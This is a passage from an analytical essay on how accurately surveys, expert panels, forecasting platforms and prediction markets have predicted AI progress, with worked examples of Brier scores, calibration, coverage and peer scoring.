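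The median has no such guarantee. If the three people say 5, 5 and 80 per cent, the median scores 0.90, worse than the average individual's 0.62. Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it keeps an error that most of the group shares, such as the superforecasters' low probabilities for AI progress.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The designers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about the next century deserve more trust, but the more accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried about AI than the others.

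Forecasting skill may still matter for long-run questions. Luck strongly affects a score on 38 questions, which weakens the measured correlation between skill and risk beliefs. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.2 × √0.25, or 0.1. With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.08, so a study of this size would usually miss a correlation that small. It would probably have detected a very strong link, but it found none.

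The next answers are due in 2030. They cover the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, US spending on computer research, and the date of the first publicly known advanced AI. These forecasts span eight years instead of three, which is closer to the timescale that concerns people worried about AI, though 2030 is still far from 2100.

### The survey about 2025

AI Digest ran the survey in which people forecast OpenAI's risk levels for 2025. It recruited the 421 participants mainly through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73 per cent reported some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human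 extinction.

Besides the risk levels, they forecast five benchmark scores, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. The last column below gives the median forecaster's expected change as a percentage of the actual change, so 100 per cent is a perfect forecast. The starting scores were published after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024.

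| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected change as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
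| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as top problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 660–890% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 that of a solution by human experts.)

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on the first six rows of the table, often by a wide margin, and less accurate on the last. Nearly all the quantities were changing fast, which made "no change" easy to beat. This doesn't show that the group was more skilful than the individuals in the 2022 tournament, who couldn't beat "no change" at all.

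Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and less reliable about effects on the wider world. The table broadly supports this, but it includes only two questions about the wider world, and the errors on them went in opposite directions. Part of the error on revenue came from the out-of-date starting figure described earlier.

The mistake on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain. Some forecasters expected a score of about 90 per cent, arguing that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks their reasons were broadly sound and is puzzled that the score stopped near 81. Together, the models Epoch AI had tested could solve 87 per cent of the problems, but no single model solved all of those.

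### Two errors that cancelled out

The median FrontierMath forecast of 40 per cent, which looks very accurate, combines answers given before and after a large jump in the best score. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2 per cent to about 24. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median of the early answers was about 30 per cent below the final score and the median of the later ones was about 10 per cent above it, so the pooled figure matched neither group's median.

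Experience with the benchmark did not prevent forecasting errors. The reviewer at Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, wrote in May 2025 that scores would clearly exceed 50 per cent by the end of the year. He now thinks he read too much into o3's sudden jump.

The date of an answer also affected the rankings. Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, came 41st out of 413 overall (about the top 10%), but eighth out of the 138 people who answered before o3 (about the top 6%). Because a few weeks can matter a great deal in this field, fixed questions allow a fair comparison only among people who answer at about the same time.

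The leaderboard had another weakness, which its organisers disclosed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project submitted forecasts while also deciding the outcomes and choosing the scoring method. He kept his entry anonymous for that reason.

### Did the 80 per cent ranges hold?

Participants could add a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value. The share of such ranges that do contain it is called coverage, and a well-calibrated forecaster's coverage should be close to 80 per cent over many questions. Epoch AI published the figures:

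| Question | Valid ranges | Contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

In total, 702 of the 906 ranges (77.5 per cent) contained the outcome. That is unusually close to the intended 80 per cent, since people's ranges are usually too narrow.

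The survey had only seven outcomes, so the 906 ranges are not independent tests. All 111 ranges for revenue, for example, were scored against the same number. If everyone had given the same range, coverage on that question would have been either 0 or 100 per cent, however well calibrated they were. Average coverage across the seven outcomes was 76.7 per cent, with a standard error of about 4 points if the outcomes were independent. This is consistent with either good calibration or ranges that were somewhat too narrow.

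Only about a third to two-fifths of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been the more careful ones. A few participants were certainly careless, because they forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on its seven tasks.

Coverage also takes no account of width. A forecaster could reach exactly 80 per cent by giving an absurdly wide range on four questions out of five and an absurdly narrow one on the fifth. A better penalty for an 80 per cent range is its width, plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. (The ten is 2 divided by 0.2, the probability left outside the range.) This is a proper score for someone who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of missing on either side. With revenue at $30.4 billion, three possible ranges compare like this:

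- $10–25 billion: 15 + 10 × 5.4 = 69
- $8–60 billion: 52
- $20–40 billion: 20

The first range missed the outcome and receives a larger penalty than the second, even though the second was nearly useless to a planner. The second and third ranges score equally on coverage.

### People with short and long timelines

Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who gave later dates. On the five benchmarks, the first group had a mean score of −0.014 and the second had +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur 39 per cent of the time.

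The forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level machines was 2030. Their accuracy doesn't favor that date over later ones, because people who gave later dates were just as accurate. The AI Futures Project says a naive reading of the results would be that such machines are on track for 2030.

One reason is that these people may disagree about something other than benchmark scores. Epoch AI points to Lifland, who expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects it to take decades. Much of their disagreement is over how far benchmark scores reflect progress toward human-level AI. If both expect the same scores next year, those scores can't show which of them is right. The organisers would need a question on which the two give clearly different probabilities. In the survey, people with short timelines did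 expect somewhat higher scores on FrontierMath, but the outcome fell close to the middle.

More participants would not have helped much either. With 10,000 people in each group, the organisers could have measured the gap in scores precisely, but still on only five benchmarks in one year.

### One participant's own marks

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, registered answers to the survey on 13 December 2024 and graded them a year later. Cotra's forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 arrived about a week after the forecast. Cotra forecast revenue of about $17 billion, a little over half the actual figure, and wrote that this forecast had "completely bombed". Cotra also overestimated public concern.

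Cotra still came third in the whole survey. A rank only compares forecasters with each other, so someone can do better than 400 others while misjudging several things badly.

In the self-assessment, Cotra also found a mistake that no score would have revealed. Cotra first attributed the revenue error to misreading the question, which asked for December's revenue multiplied by 12, not the year's total. The total for 2025 was close to $17 billion, which matched the forecast. But Cotra then realised that the forecast had come from multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, and that figure was already annualised, so the match was a coincidence.

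Cotra's median forecast for the same three companies in 2026 is $110 billion, with a 20 per cent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 per cent chance of more than $300 billion. Cotra also listed five things that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five that it probably wouldn't, each with about 80 per cent confidence. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project also ran a new survey, which closed on 25 January 2026 and covers topics including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. Most of its questions run to the end of December, so it can't be graded fairly until then.

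### A panel that answers again and again

The LEAP survey asks experts, superforecasters and the public new questions every month or so. Its panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In the second round, 120 of the 277 experts who replied were computer scientists or worked in the AI industry, and the other 157 were economists or worked at policy think tanks. The experts therefore have very different knowledge of how AI systems work.

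Panellists give a range as well as a central estimate. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, and would have remained even if they had all agreed on a central estimate. A headline such as "experts expect 20 per cent" omits both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

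The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, has so far commented on the panel's accuracy mainly question by question. One example is its comment on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within a few weeks.

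That is a bad miss, but the measure is coarse. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and each of the four best earlier models had solved one. Each additional solution adds 6.7 percentage points, and a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each problem would have a standard error of 12 points. Noise that large could occasionally raise a score from 14 to 33 per cent, but the scores kept rising.

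### Todd's audit

Todd (2026), a LEAP member, made the most extensive check of LEAP's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened by October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that experts underestimated it less.

Four of the comparisons are for the end of 2026:

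| Question | Panel | Todd | Reached already |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hardest problems | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task done with 80% success | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn (superforecasters) | $225bn, for leading AI companies | $100bn by July 2026 |

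The third row uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 80 per cent. Todd writes that most panellists expected three hours by the end of the year and that AI got there in April, which is slightly unfair to them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published the result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, a few days before the survey closed. It was above the public's median of 3 hours but below the medians of the experts and superforecasters. But the figure had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so most of the growth that panellists expected by December took less than three weeks.

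Todd's audit has the bias, described earlier, of any grading before a deadline. In October, a forecast for December can already be proved too low, but it can't yet be proved too high if the quantity is still rising. Todd suspects that his revenue forecast of $225 billion was too optimistic, but nobody could mark it as a miss in October, whereas the superforecasters' $90 billion had been too low since July. Cotra's $110 billion, which also includes xAI, will probably turn out too low as well.

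This bias can't explain the size of the largest misses. A FrontierMath score of 94 per cent, reached months before the deadline, is nearly three times Todd's forecast and close to the 97 per cent he expected in 2030. The bias also doesn't affect forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 per cent.

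Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends. That is sensible under uncertainty, but it guarantees an error whichever trend continues. Second, a benchmark score tends to grow exponentially early on, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent corresponds to a later rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will fall further behind until the score approaches its maximum.

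Todd graded five of his formal forecasts. In three cases the outcome fell inside his range, and in the other two his forecast was far too low. He and most of the others were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, which an audit restricted to benchmarks would not have shown.

### Who answers, and about what

Comparing the two surveys suggests how much the choice of participants matters. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest's volunteers expected a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent by the end of 2025. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, when more evidence was available, and predicted only 32 per cent for the end of 2026, though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The volunteers' forecast was better, even though the typical volunteer was fairly new to the field.

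The participants weren't a random sample. People who read a newsletter about fast AI progress are more likely to expect fast AI progress, and in 2025 they happened to be right about several benchmarks. In a slow year the same people might have done badly. The results also can't show what AI researchers or the public would have said, because the organisers sampled neither group.

The choice of topics has a similar effect. About half of the 2025 survey covered benchmarks related to AI research, because its organisers wanted to know whether AI might soon speed up its own development. Organisers also tend to choose benchmarks on which the best score is still low, since there is little to forecast about a test that AI has nearly mastered. These low scores have plenty of room to rise and hardly any to fall. A group that underestimates them may be underestimating progress only on the tests that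 people find interesting, rather than AI's overall effects.

LEAP's main strength is that it asks the same people again. In the summer of 2025 and the following spring, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact AI will have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, new recruits can't explain the rise. Superforecasters had also become the more optimistic group on some questions. Their median year for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. In 2022, the experts had been the more optimistic group.

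### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when several groups of forecasters considered how soon AI would solve another. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that formally validating the result could take several years, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

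In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. The solution came about 28 years earlier, but a median shows little about how likely forecasters thought an early solution was. If the chance per year were constant, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4 per cent chance of a solution by September 2026.

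LEAP's panellists were less sceptical when they answered in August and September 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, rising to 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them said at least 50 per cent and another quarter said 10 per cent or less. For 2040, the top tenth said 95 per cent or more and the bottom tenth said 10 per cent or less.

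Their written reasons partly explain this. Optimists often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They also noted that computers can check proofs, which makes it easier to train AI on mathematics. Pessimists replied that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium Prize problem can take up a whole career. Several thought that current AI systems could not produce the new concepts a solution would need.

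Other low forecasts reflected the LEAP question's rules. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only helped, five specialists would also have to agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the two-year wait made a "yes" by the end of 2027 almost impossible, because someone would have had to publish a solution before the end of 2025. He therefore gave it a 2 per cent chance. His forecasts were 40 per cent for 2030, twice the panel's median, and 80 per cent for 2040.

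The forecasts for 2027 will almost certainly get excellent scores, even though OpenAI published its system's solution more than a year before the deadline. Todd calls his estimate of 7 per cent by December 2027 "woefully off". If he gave that estimate in answer to the LEAP question, it will almost certainly get a Brier score of 0.005.

| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score if the proof itself counts | Brier score under LEAP's rules |
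|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Todd, 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Someone who foresaw the proof and ignored the rules, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Mayland answered the question he was asked and deserves the good score. But the score doesn't show that he, or the median expert, foresaw how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. His 40 per cent for 2030 is more revealing because, allowing for the wait, it means he thought a proof by the end of 2028 was a serious possibility.

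The median expert's 10 per cent for 2027 is puzzling, because anyone who took the two-year wait into account should have been close to zero. Many of the experts must have overlooked the wait or read the question more loosely. In that case they were estimating when the proof would appear. If the chance of a proof is constant over time, 10 per cent by the end of 2027 implies a chance of about 4 or 5 per cent within the first year. A grader can't tell from the probabilities alone whether a panellist doubted that a proof would be found in time or that the formal requirements would be met, but can check the written reasons that LEAP collects.

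Metaculus users worked with other definitions. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, but does not require a two-year wait. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave about a 27 per cent chance to a date before 2030. In *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, the Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next problem to be solved, whenever that happened. That forecast stood at 38 per cent in November 2025, far higher than the chance most people gave to a solution within a year. Both estimates can be right, since human mathematicians were not expected to solve one soon either.

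One of Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also looks wrong after the autumn's results. Cotra gave a probability of about 80 per cent that, by the end of the year, AI would still be unable to write from scratch a paper publishable in a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. Cotra expected about one of the five claims in that group to fail, so this miss alone doesn't suggest overconfidence.

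LEAP's question about 2030 is still open. If a suitable outlet published the Navier–Stokes solution in 2026, the two-year wait would end in 2028, in time for a "yes". But the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture more than seven years after the proof appeared, and a similar delay would last until 2033. The median expert's forecast of 20 per cent will score 0.64 if the institute accepts the solution by the deadline and 0.04 if it doesn't.

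## The records of forecasting platforms and markets

LEAP's panellists answer once per round, but people on a forecasting platform or prediction market can change their forecasts at any time, and the software timestamps and stores every version. Nobody can quietly drop a failed prediction or later claim to have made a different one. These records are far larger than any survey's, but only a small part of them concerns AI. In March 2023, for example, Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category held 199 of its 5,335 questions.

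### How a platform keeps score

A platform combines its users' forecasts into one. Metaculus publishes a median called the Community Prediction, which gives recent forecasts more weight. In 2023 it also published a Metaculus Prediction, for which it gave more weight to users with good records and then "extremised" the result, or pushed the probability away from 50 per cent. One way to do this is to square the odds. A forecast of 70 per cent has odds of 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or 84 per cent.

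A prediction market combines traders' forecasts into a price. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 70 cents as a 70 per cent chance. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest, use real money, while Manifold uses play money.

Once somebody resolves a question, the software scores the forecasts and adds them to a public record. The record usually includes a calibration chart, which groups forecasts by their probability and plots the share of each group that came true. Scores depend heavily on which forecasts are counted. In 2023 Metaculus's page showed a community Brier score of 0.092 across all topics using the forecasts standing at resolution, which was the default, and 0.126 when averaged over the whole life of each question. The lower figure includes many forecasts from days when the answer was already fairly obvious.

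The software also can't score a question that nobody resolves. When Dillon published his 2021 review of Metaculus's AI questions, someone who had written many of them promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but eighteen months later this hadn't happened.

### "Near chance"

The best-known dispute over a platform's AI record dates from 2023. The disputed questions had all resolved by the middle of that year, only months after ChatGPT's release, but the arguments apply to any platform's record.

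A critic found that the Community Prediction had a time-averaged Brier score of 0.237 in the "artificial intelligence" category. Always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25, so the critic called the performance close to random. The Metaculus Prediction did much better in the same category, at 0.168.

Metaculus replied that the category covered only some of its AI questions. Its staff gathered every resolved question under four AI headings, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 about numbers or dates, and scored them all:

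| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

("Knowing nothing" means 50 per cent in the first column and an equal chance for every value in the permitted range in the second.)

The gap between 0.237 and 0.207 may be noise. The critic's data had 33 scored questions in the category. If those are the ones that averaged 0.237, the other 31 averaged about 0.175. Scores on single questions vary so much that the difference between these two small groups is only about 1.3 standard errors.

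Metaculus mainly argued that a score near 0.25 might come from hard questions rather than ignorance. A calibrated forecaster expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) on a question with true probability *p*, so even a perfect judge of probabilities expects to do worse than 0.207 when *p* is between 30 and 70 per cent.

This is right, and so is the claim that 0.207 was not a fluke, which means the forecasts contained some information. As a rough check, suppose every forecast had been either 29 or 71 per cent and the outcomes had been coin tosses unrelated to the forecasts. The average score would then have been about 0.29, and 64 independent questions would have produced 0.207 or better less than once in a thousand tries.

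But a constant forecast of 50 per cent is easy to beat. In the critic's sample, 36.5 per cent of the AI questions resolved yes, so someone who forecast 36.5 per cent every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community. If the share was similar among all 64 questions, the community's lead over this baseline is 0.025, compared with 0.043 over a constant 50 per cent. This baseline is a little unfair, because nobody knew the share in advance. Metaculus also compared its score with the 0.33 that random probabilities would earn, but nobody forecasts by choosing probabilities at random.

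### Could the test have found a problem?

Metaculus then ran a simulation in which each of the 64 questions resolved yes with the average probability that the community had given it. In nearly a quarter of the runs, the score was worse than 0.207. The data therefore couldn't rule out perfect calibration, though Metaculus added that it wasn't claiming perfect calibration.

The real score was still worse than the scores in about three-quarters of the runs in the same simulation, which is at most a slight sign of overconfidence.

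A calibration test on 64 questions would often miss large errors. Suppose a forecaster gives 64 independent claims a 70 per cent chance each, when each really has a 60 per cent chance. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25, the same as for answering 50 per cent every time. A test at the usual 5 per cent level would fail to detect this error about half the time.

Some errors would escape however many questions there were. Take a forecaster who is 15 points too high about everything, and who says 65 per cent when the truth is 50 and 35 per cent when the truth is 20. With equal numbers of each, the expected Brier score is

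½ × 0.2725 + ½ × 0.1825 = 0.2275

which is exactly what the forecaster would expect if both probabilities were right. The bias hurts on the first group and helps on the second, where it makes the forecaster too timid. A check on the average score won't find it, but counting the yeses will.

Something like this seems to have happened in Dillon's sample. The community's forecasts implied about 17 yeses when there were 11, yet their Brier score of 0.2027 was about as good as the 0.2032 expected of perfectly calibrated forecasts.

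### Numbers, benchmarks and papers

The evidence for Metaculus's forecasts was stronger on questions about numbers and dates, where the community's error, measured by CRPS, was 44 per cent below the baseline. When Metaculus staff resampled the questions to test how much luck could affect the result, the community did as badly as the baseline in fewer than one run in a thousand.

Beating this baseline may not show much skill, however, because the person who writes a question also chooses its range. If the range runs absurdly high, anyone who notices will beat an even spread. Forecasts can also beat it easily while being far too confident. Dillon looked at 16 resolved questions about quantities and checked whether the outcome fell within the middle half of the forecast, which should contain it 50 per cent of the time. It did so twice. If the questions were independent and the forecasts calibrated,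 two or fewer would happen about once in 480 tries. Of the 14 misses, eight pointed to faster AI progress than forecast and six to slower, so the forecasters' main fault was overconfidence, with little bias in either direction. Both successes were about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, where extending the trend probably works well.

Metaculus's reply contains a hint of the same problem. Its more sophisticated forecast did worse than the plain median on numbers and dates, and its staff explained in the discussion that the community had been overconfident on the worst questions. Extremising then increased that overconfidence.

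A tournament shows more clearly which way the forecasts erred. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned Metaculus forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress. The tournament offered cash prizes, and the questions looked ahead from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. For each of these, a grader can record how much probability the forecast put on values below the actual one. If the forecasts are unbiased and their ranges have the right width, these figures should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent.

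Over all 69 questions they did. But the subjects differed:

- AI did better on benchmarks than the forecasts implied.
- Computing power and the number of publications grew less than the forecasts implied.
- Economic indicators also came in slightly low, though chance could explain that.

So "no bias overall" was partly two errors cancelling out. Some of the other measures had little to do with AI's abilities or its effects, and therefore the results don't show that forecasters underrate the abilities and overrate the effects. One measure was based on a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers over six months may depend on when conferences set their deadlines.

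The tournament's forecasts beat an even spread about 70 per cent of the time. One of Metaculus's researchers pointed out that even a perfect forecast may do no better. For the total of two dice, the perfect forecast gives 7 the highest chance and 2 and 12 the lowest, and it beats an even spread over the eleven totals only when the total is between 5 and 9, which happens two-thirds of the time. A better comparison is with other Metaculus questions about quantities. On a log scale where an even spread scores zero and higher is better, the tournament averaged 0.70 and all such questions averaged 2.17. This comparison is still somewhat unfair to the tournament, because many of its questions stopped taking forecasts more than a year before they resolved.

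### A million resolved questions

Newer studies have far more data. In October 2026, Michael Gilead's group at Tel Aviv University published an analysis in *PNAS* of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subjects. Events with a stated chance of *p* per cent happened about *p* per cent of the time. This was already true after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Forecasts became more accurate as the date approached, mainly because people got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

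The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published summary, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes with approval in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, is more careful and mentions "systematic tendencies toward over- or underestimation in highly consequential areas".

In technology, one of those areas, the platforms gave events too high a probability, as they did in military conflicts and international relations. They gave election events too low a probability. Technology covers much more than AI, but this is the closest the large studies come to an AI figure. The smaller studies found errors in the same direction. Dillon found fewer yes outcomes than forecast, and Hoga and Lehmann found that events without a fixed date happened less often than forecasters said.

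This is compatible with Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated AI, because the two findings concern different kinds of question. Forecasters guessed too low when predicting the best score on a benchmark that AI was rapidly mastering, where there is no status quo answer. When asked whether a company would release a product or a government would pass a law by a certain date, which often requires several things to go right before the deadline, they gave probabilities that were too high. The same person could easily make both mistakes, and a record that mixes the two kinds of question may look unbiased, as the 2019 tournament's did.

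Good average calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. If half the contracts priced at 70 cents pay out 80 per cent of the time and the other half 60 per cent, the calibration chart shows no error at that price, even though every contract was mispriced by 10 cents.

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, calls calibration "kind of a dumb standard" because a forecaster who always says 50 per cent can meet it. He instead uses Brier scores to compare the markets with other forecasts. The markets did well, and only sports betting odds were consistently hard for them to beat. Contracts with more money in them were not systematically more accurate.

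That last comparison is hard to interpret because traders put money into questions they find interesting, and those may be harder or easier than average. Decker therefore looked at traders who had just won a bet on Polymarket. They tend to spend their winnings on subjects they already trade, so a lucky win on an election can send extra money into New York weather contracts, for example. This money arrives more or less at random, and in the short run it made no difference to accuracy. A large sum bet on an AI contract is therefore poor evidence that its price is right, although the prospect of a large market might persuade people to do better research.

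Success in one subject doesn't guarantee success in another either. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) found in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* that markets did worse than simple methods at forecasting epidemics, a subject in which most traders have no training.

### Prices too close to 50 cents

A second 2026 study, Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts to measure how the calibration of prices varies with the subject and the time left. For each subject and time span, Le estimated the factor *b* by which to multiply the logarithm of the odds to make prices match the outcomes. Prices need no correction if *b* is 1, are too close to 50 cents if it is above 1, and are too extreme if it is below 1.

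Political prices needed the largest correction away from 50 cents. In the week before a political contract on Kalshi resolved, *b* was about 1.8, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a chance of about 83 per cent. Short-term weather prices were too extreme, with *b* between 0.69 and 0.97 in the last two days. Averaged over all subjects and trade sizes, *b* was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 for trades more than a month ahead.

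Le has no category for AI or technology, but contracts on AI milestones usually run for months. If the average for long horizons applied to them, a price of 20 cents would mean a chance of about 14 per cent. A pull towards 50 cents raises the price of unlikely events, which could be one reason why technological events look overpriced.

Le's figures are less certain than one might expect from 353 million trades. The 4.9 million political trades in the Kalshi data cover only 6,609 contracts, or about 740 trades per outcome, and many of those contracts concern the same election. Le estimates that roughly half the variation in *b* is noise.

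*Mantic Monday*, a 2021 post on Astral Codex Ten, discusses another problem with markets on very distant milestones. Money in a contract can't earn a return elsewhere. At 5 per cent a year, an investment doubles in about 14 years. Even someone certain that a milestone will arrive by a deadline 14 years away therefore has no reason to pay more than about 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 on that date, unless the market pays interest on the stake. A price of 60 cents could persist even if every trader thought the milestone's probability was much higher than 60 per cent. One remedy is for the market to invest the stakes in an index fund and pay the winner the proceeds.

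### Comparing people on the same questions

A platform with thousands of questions lets its users choose which ones to answer, so they can improve their average Brier score, where lower is better, by choosing easy ones. A forecaster with perfect judgement can expect a score of about 0.03 on events that are 97 per cent likely, but 0.24 on AI milestones that are 60 per cent likely.

A relative score avoids most of this by comparing people on the same question. Metaculus's peer score takes the logarithm of the probability that you gave to the outcome, subtracts the average of the same figure for everyone else, and multiplies by 100. Suppose three people give an event 90, 60 and 30 per cent, and it happens:

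| Forecast | Logarithm | Average for the other two | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.105 | −0.857 | +75.2 |
| 60% | −0.511 | −0.655 | +14.4 |
| 30% | −1.204 | −0.308 | −89.6 |

The scores add up to zero. On an easy question everyone gives nearly the same answer, so there is hardly anything to win.

A peer score, like a rank, can't show whether any forecaster was good. If the three had said 9, 6 and 3 per cent, their peer scores would not change, even though all of them would have given a very low probability to something that happened. Peer scores therefore can't be used to judge whether forecasters as a group foresaw AI's progress.

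Forecasters can still gain an advantage by choosing which questions to answer. For example, they can wait for news and answer only the questions where the crowd hasn't reacted to it yet. A contest can prevent this by giving everyone the same list of questions and collecting all the forecasts at the same time.

Trading profit is another relative score, since one trader's gain is another's loss. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder at a conference who said his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That would be very hard to do by luck alone, but conferences attract winners, and people who lost money are less likely to talk about it. Profit can also be high when accuracy is not. *Automated Oracle* reports that some AI models with mediocre Brier scores made good returns in simulated betting by spotting upsets in sport.

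### Copying the crowd

Scoring rules that are proper for a single forecast can still give people bad reasons to forecast. In 2021, users argued over the points that Metaculus then awarded. On many questions, users would gain points even if they were as wrong as possible. According to *Mantic Monday*, someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would collect more points than someone who spent an hour researching one question.

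Anthony Aguirre, Metaculus's founder, defended the system by arguing that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions. He also argued that point-hunters would do little damage, because their best strategy was to repeat the existing forecast, which would leave it unchanged. But if a thousand people forecast 35.8 per cent, their agreement looks like strong evidence, even though most of them may have added no information.

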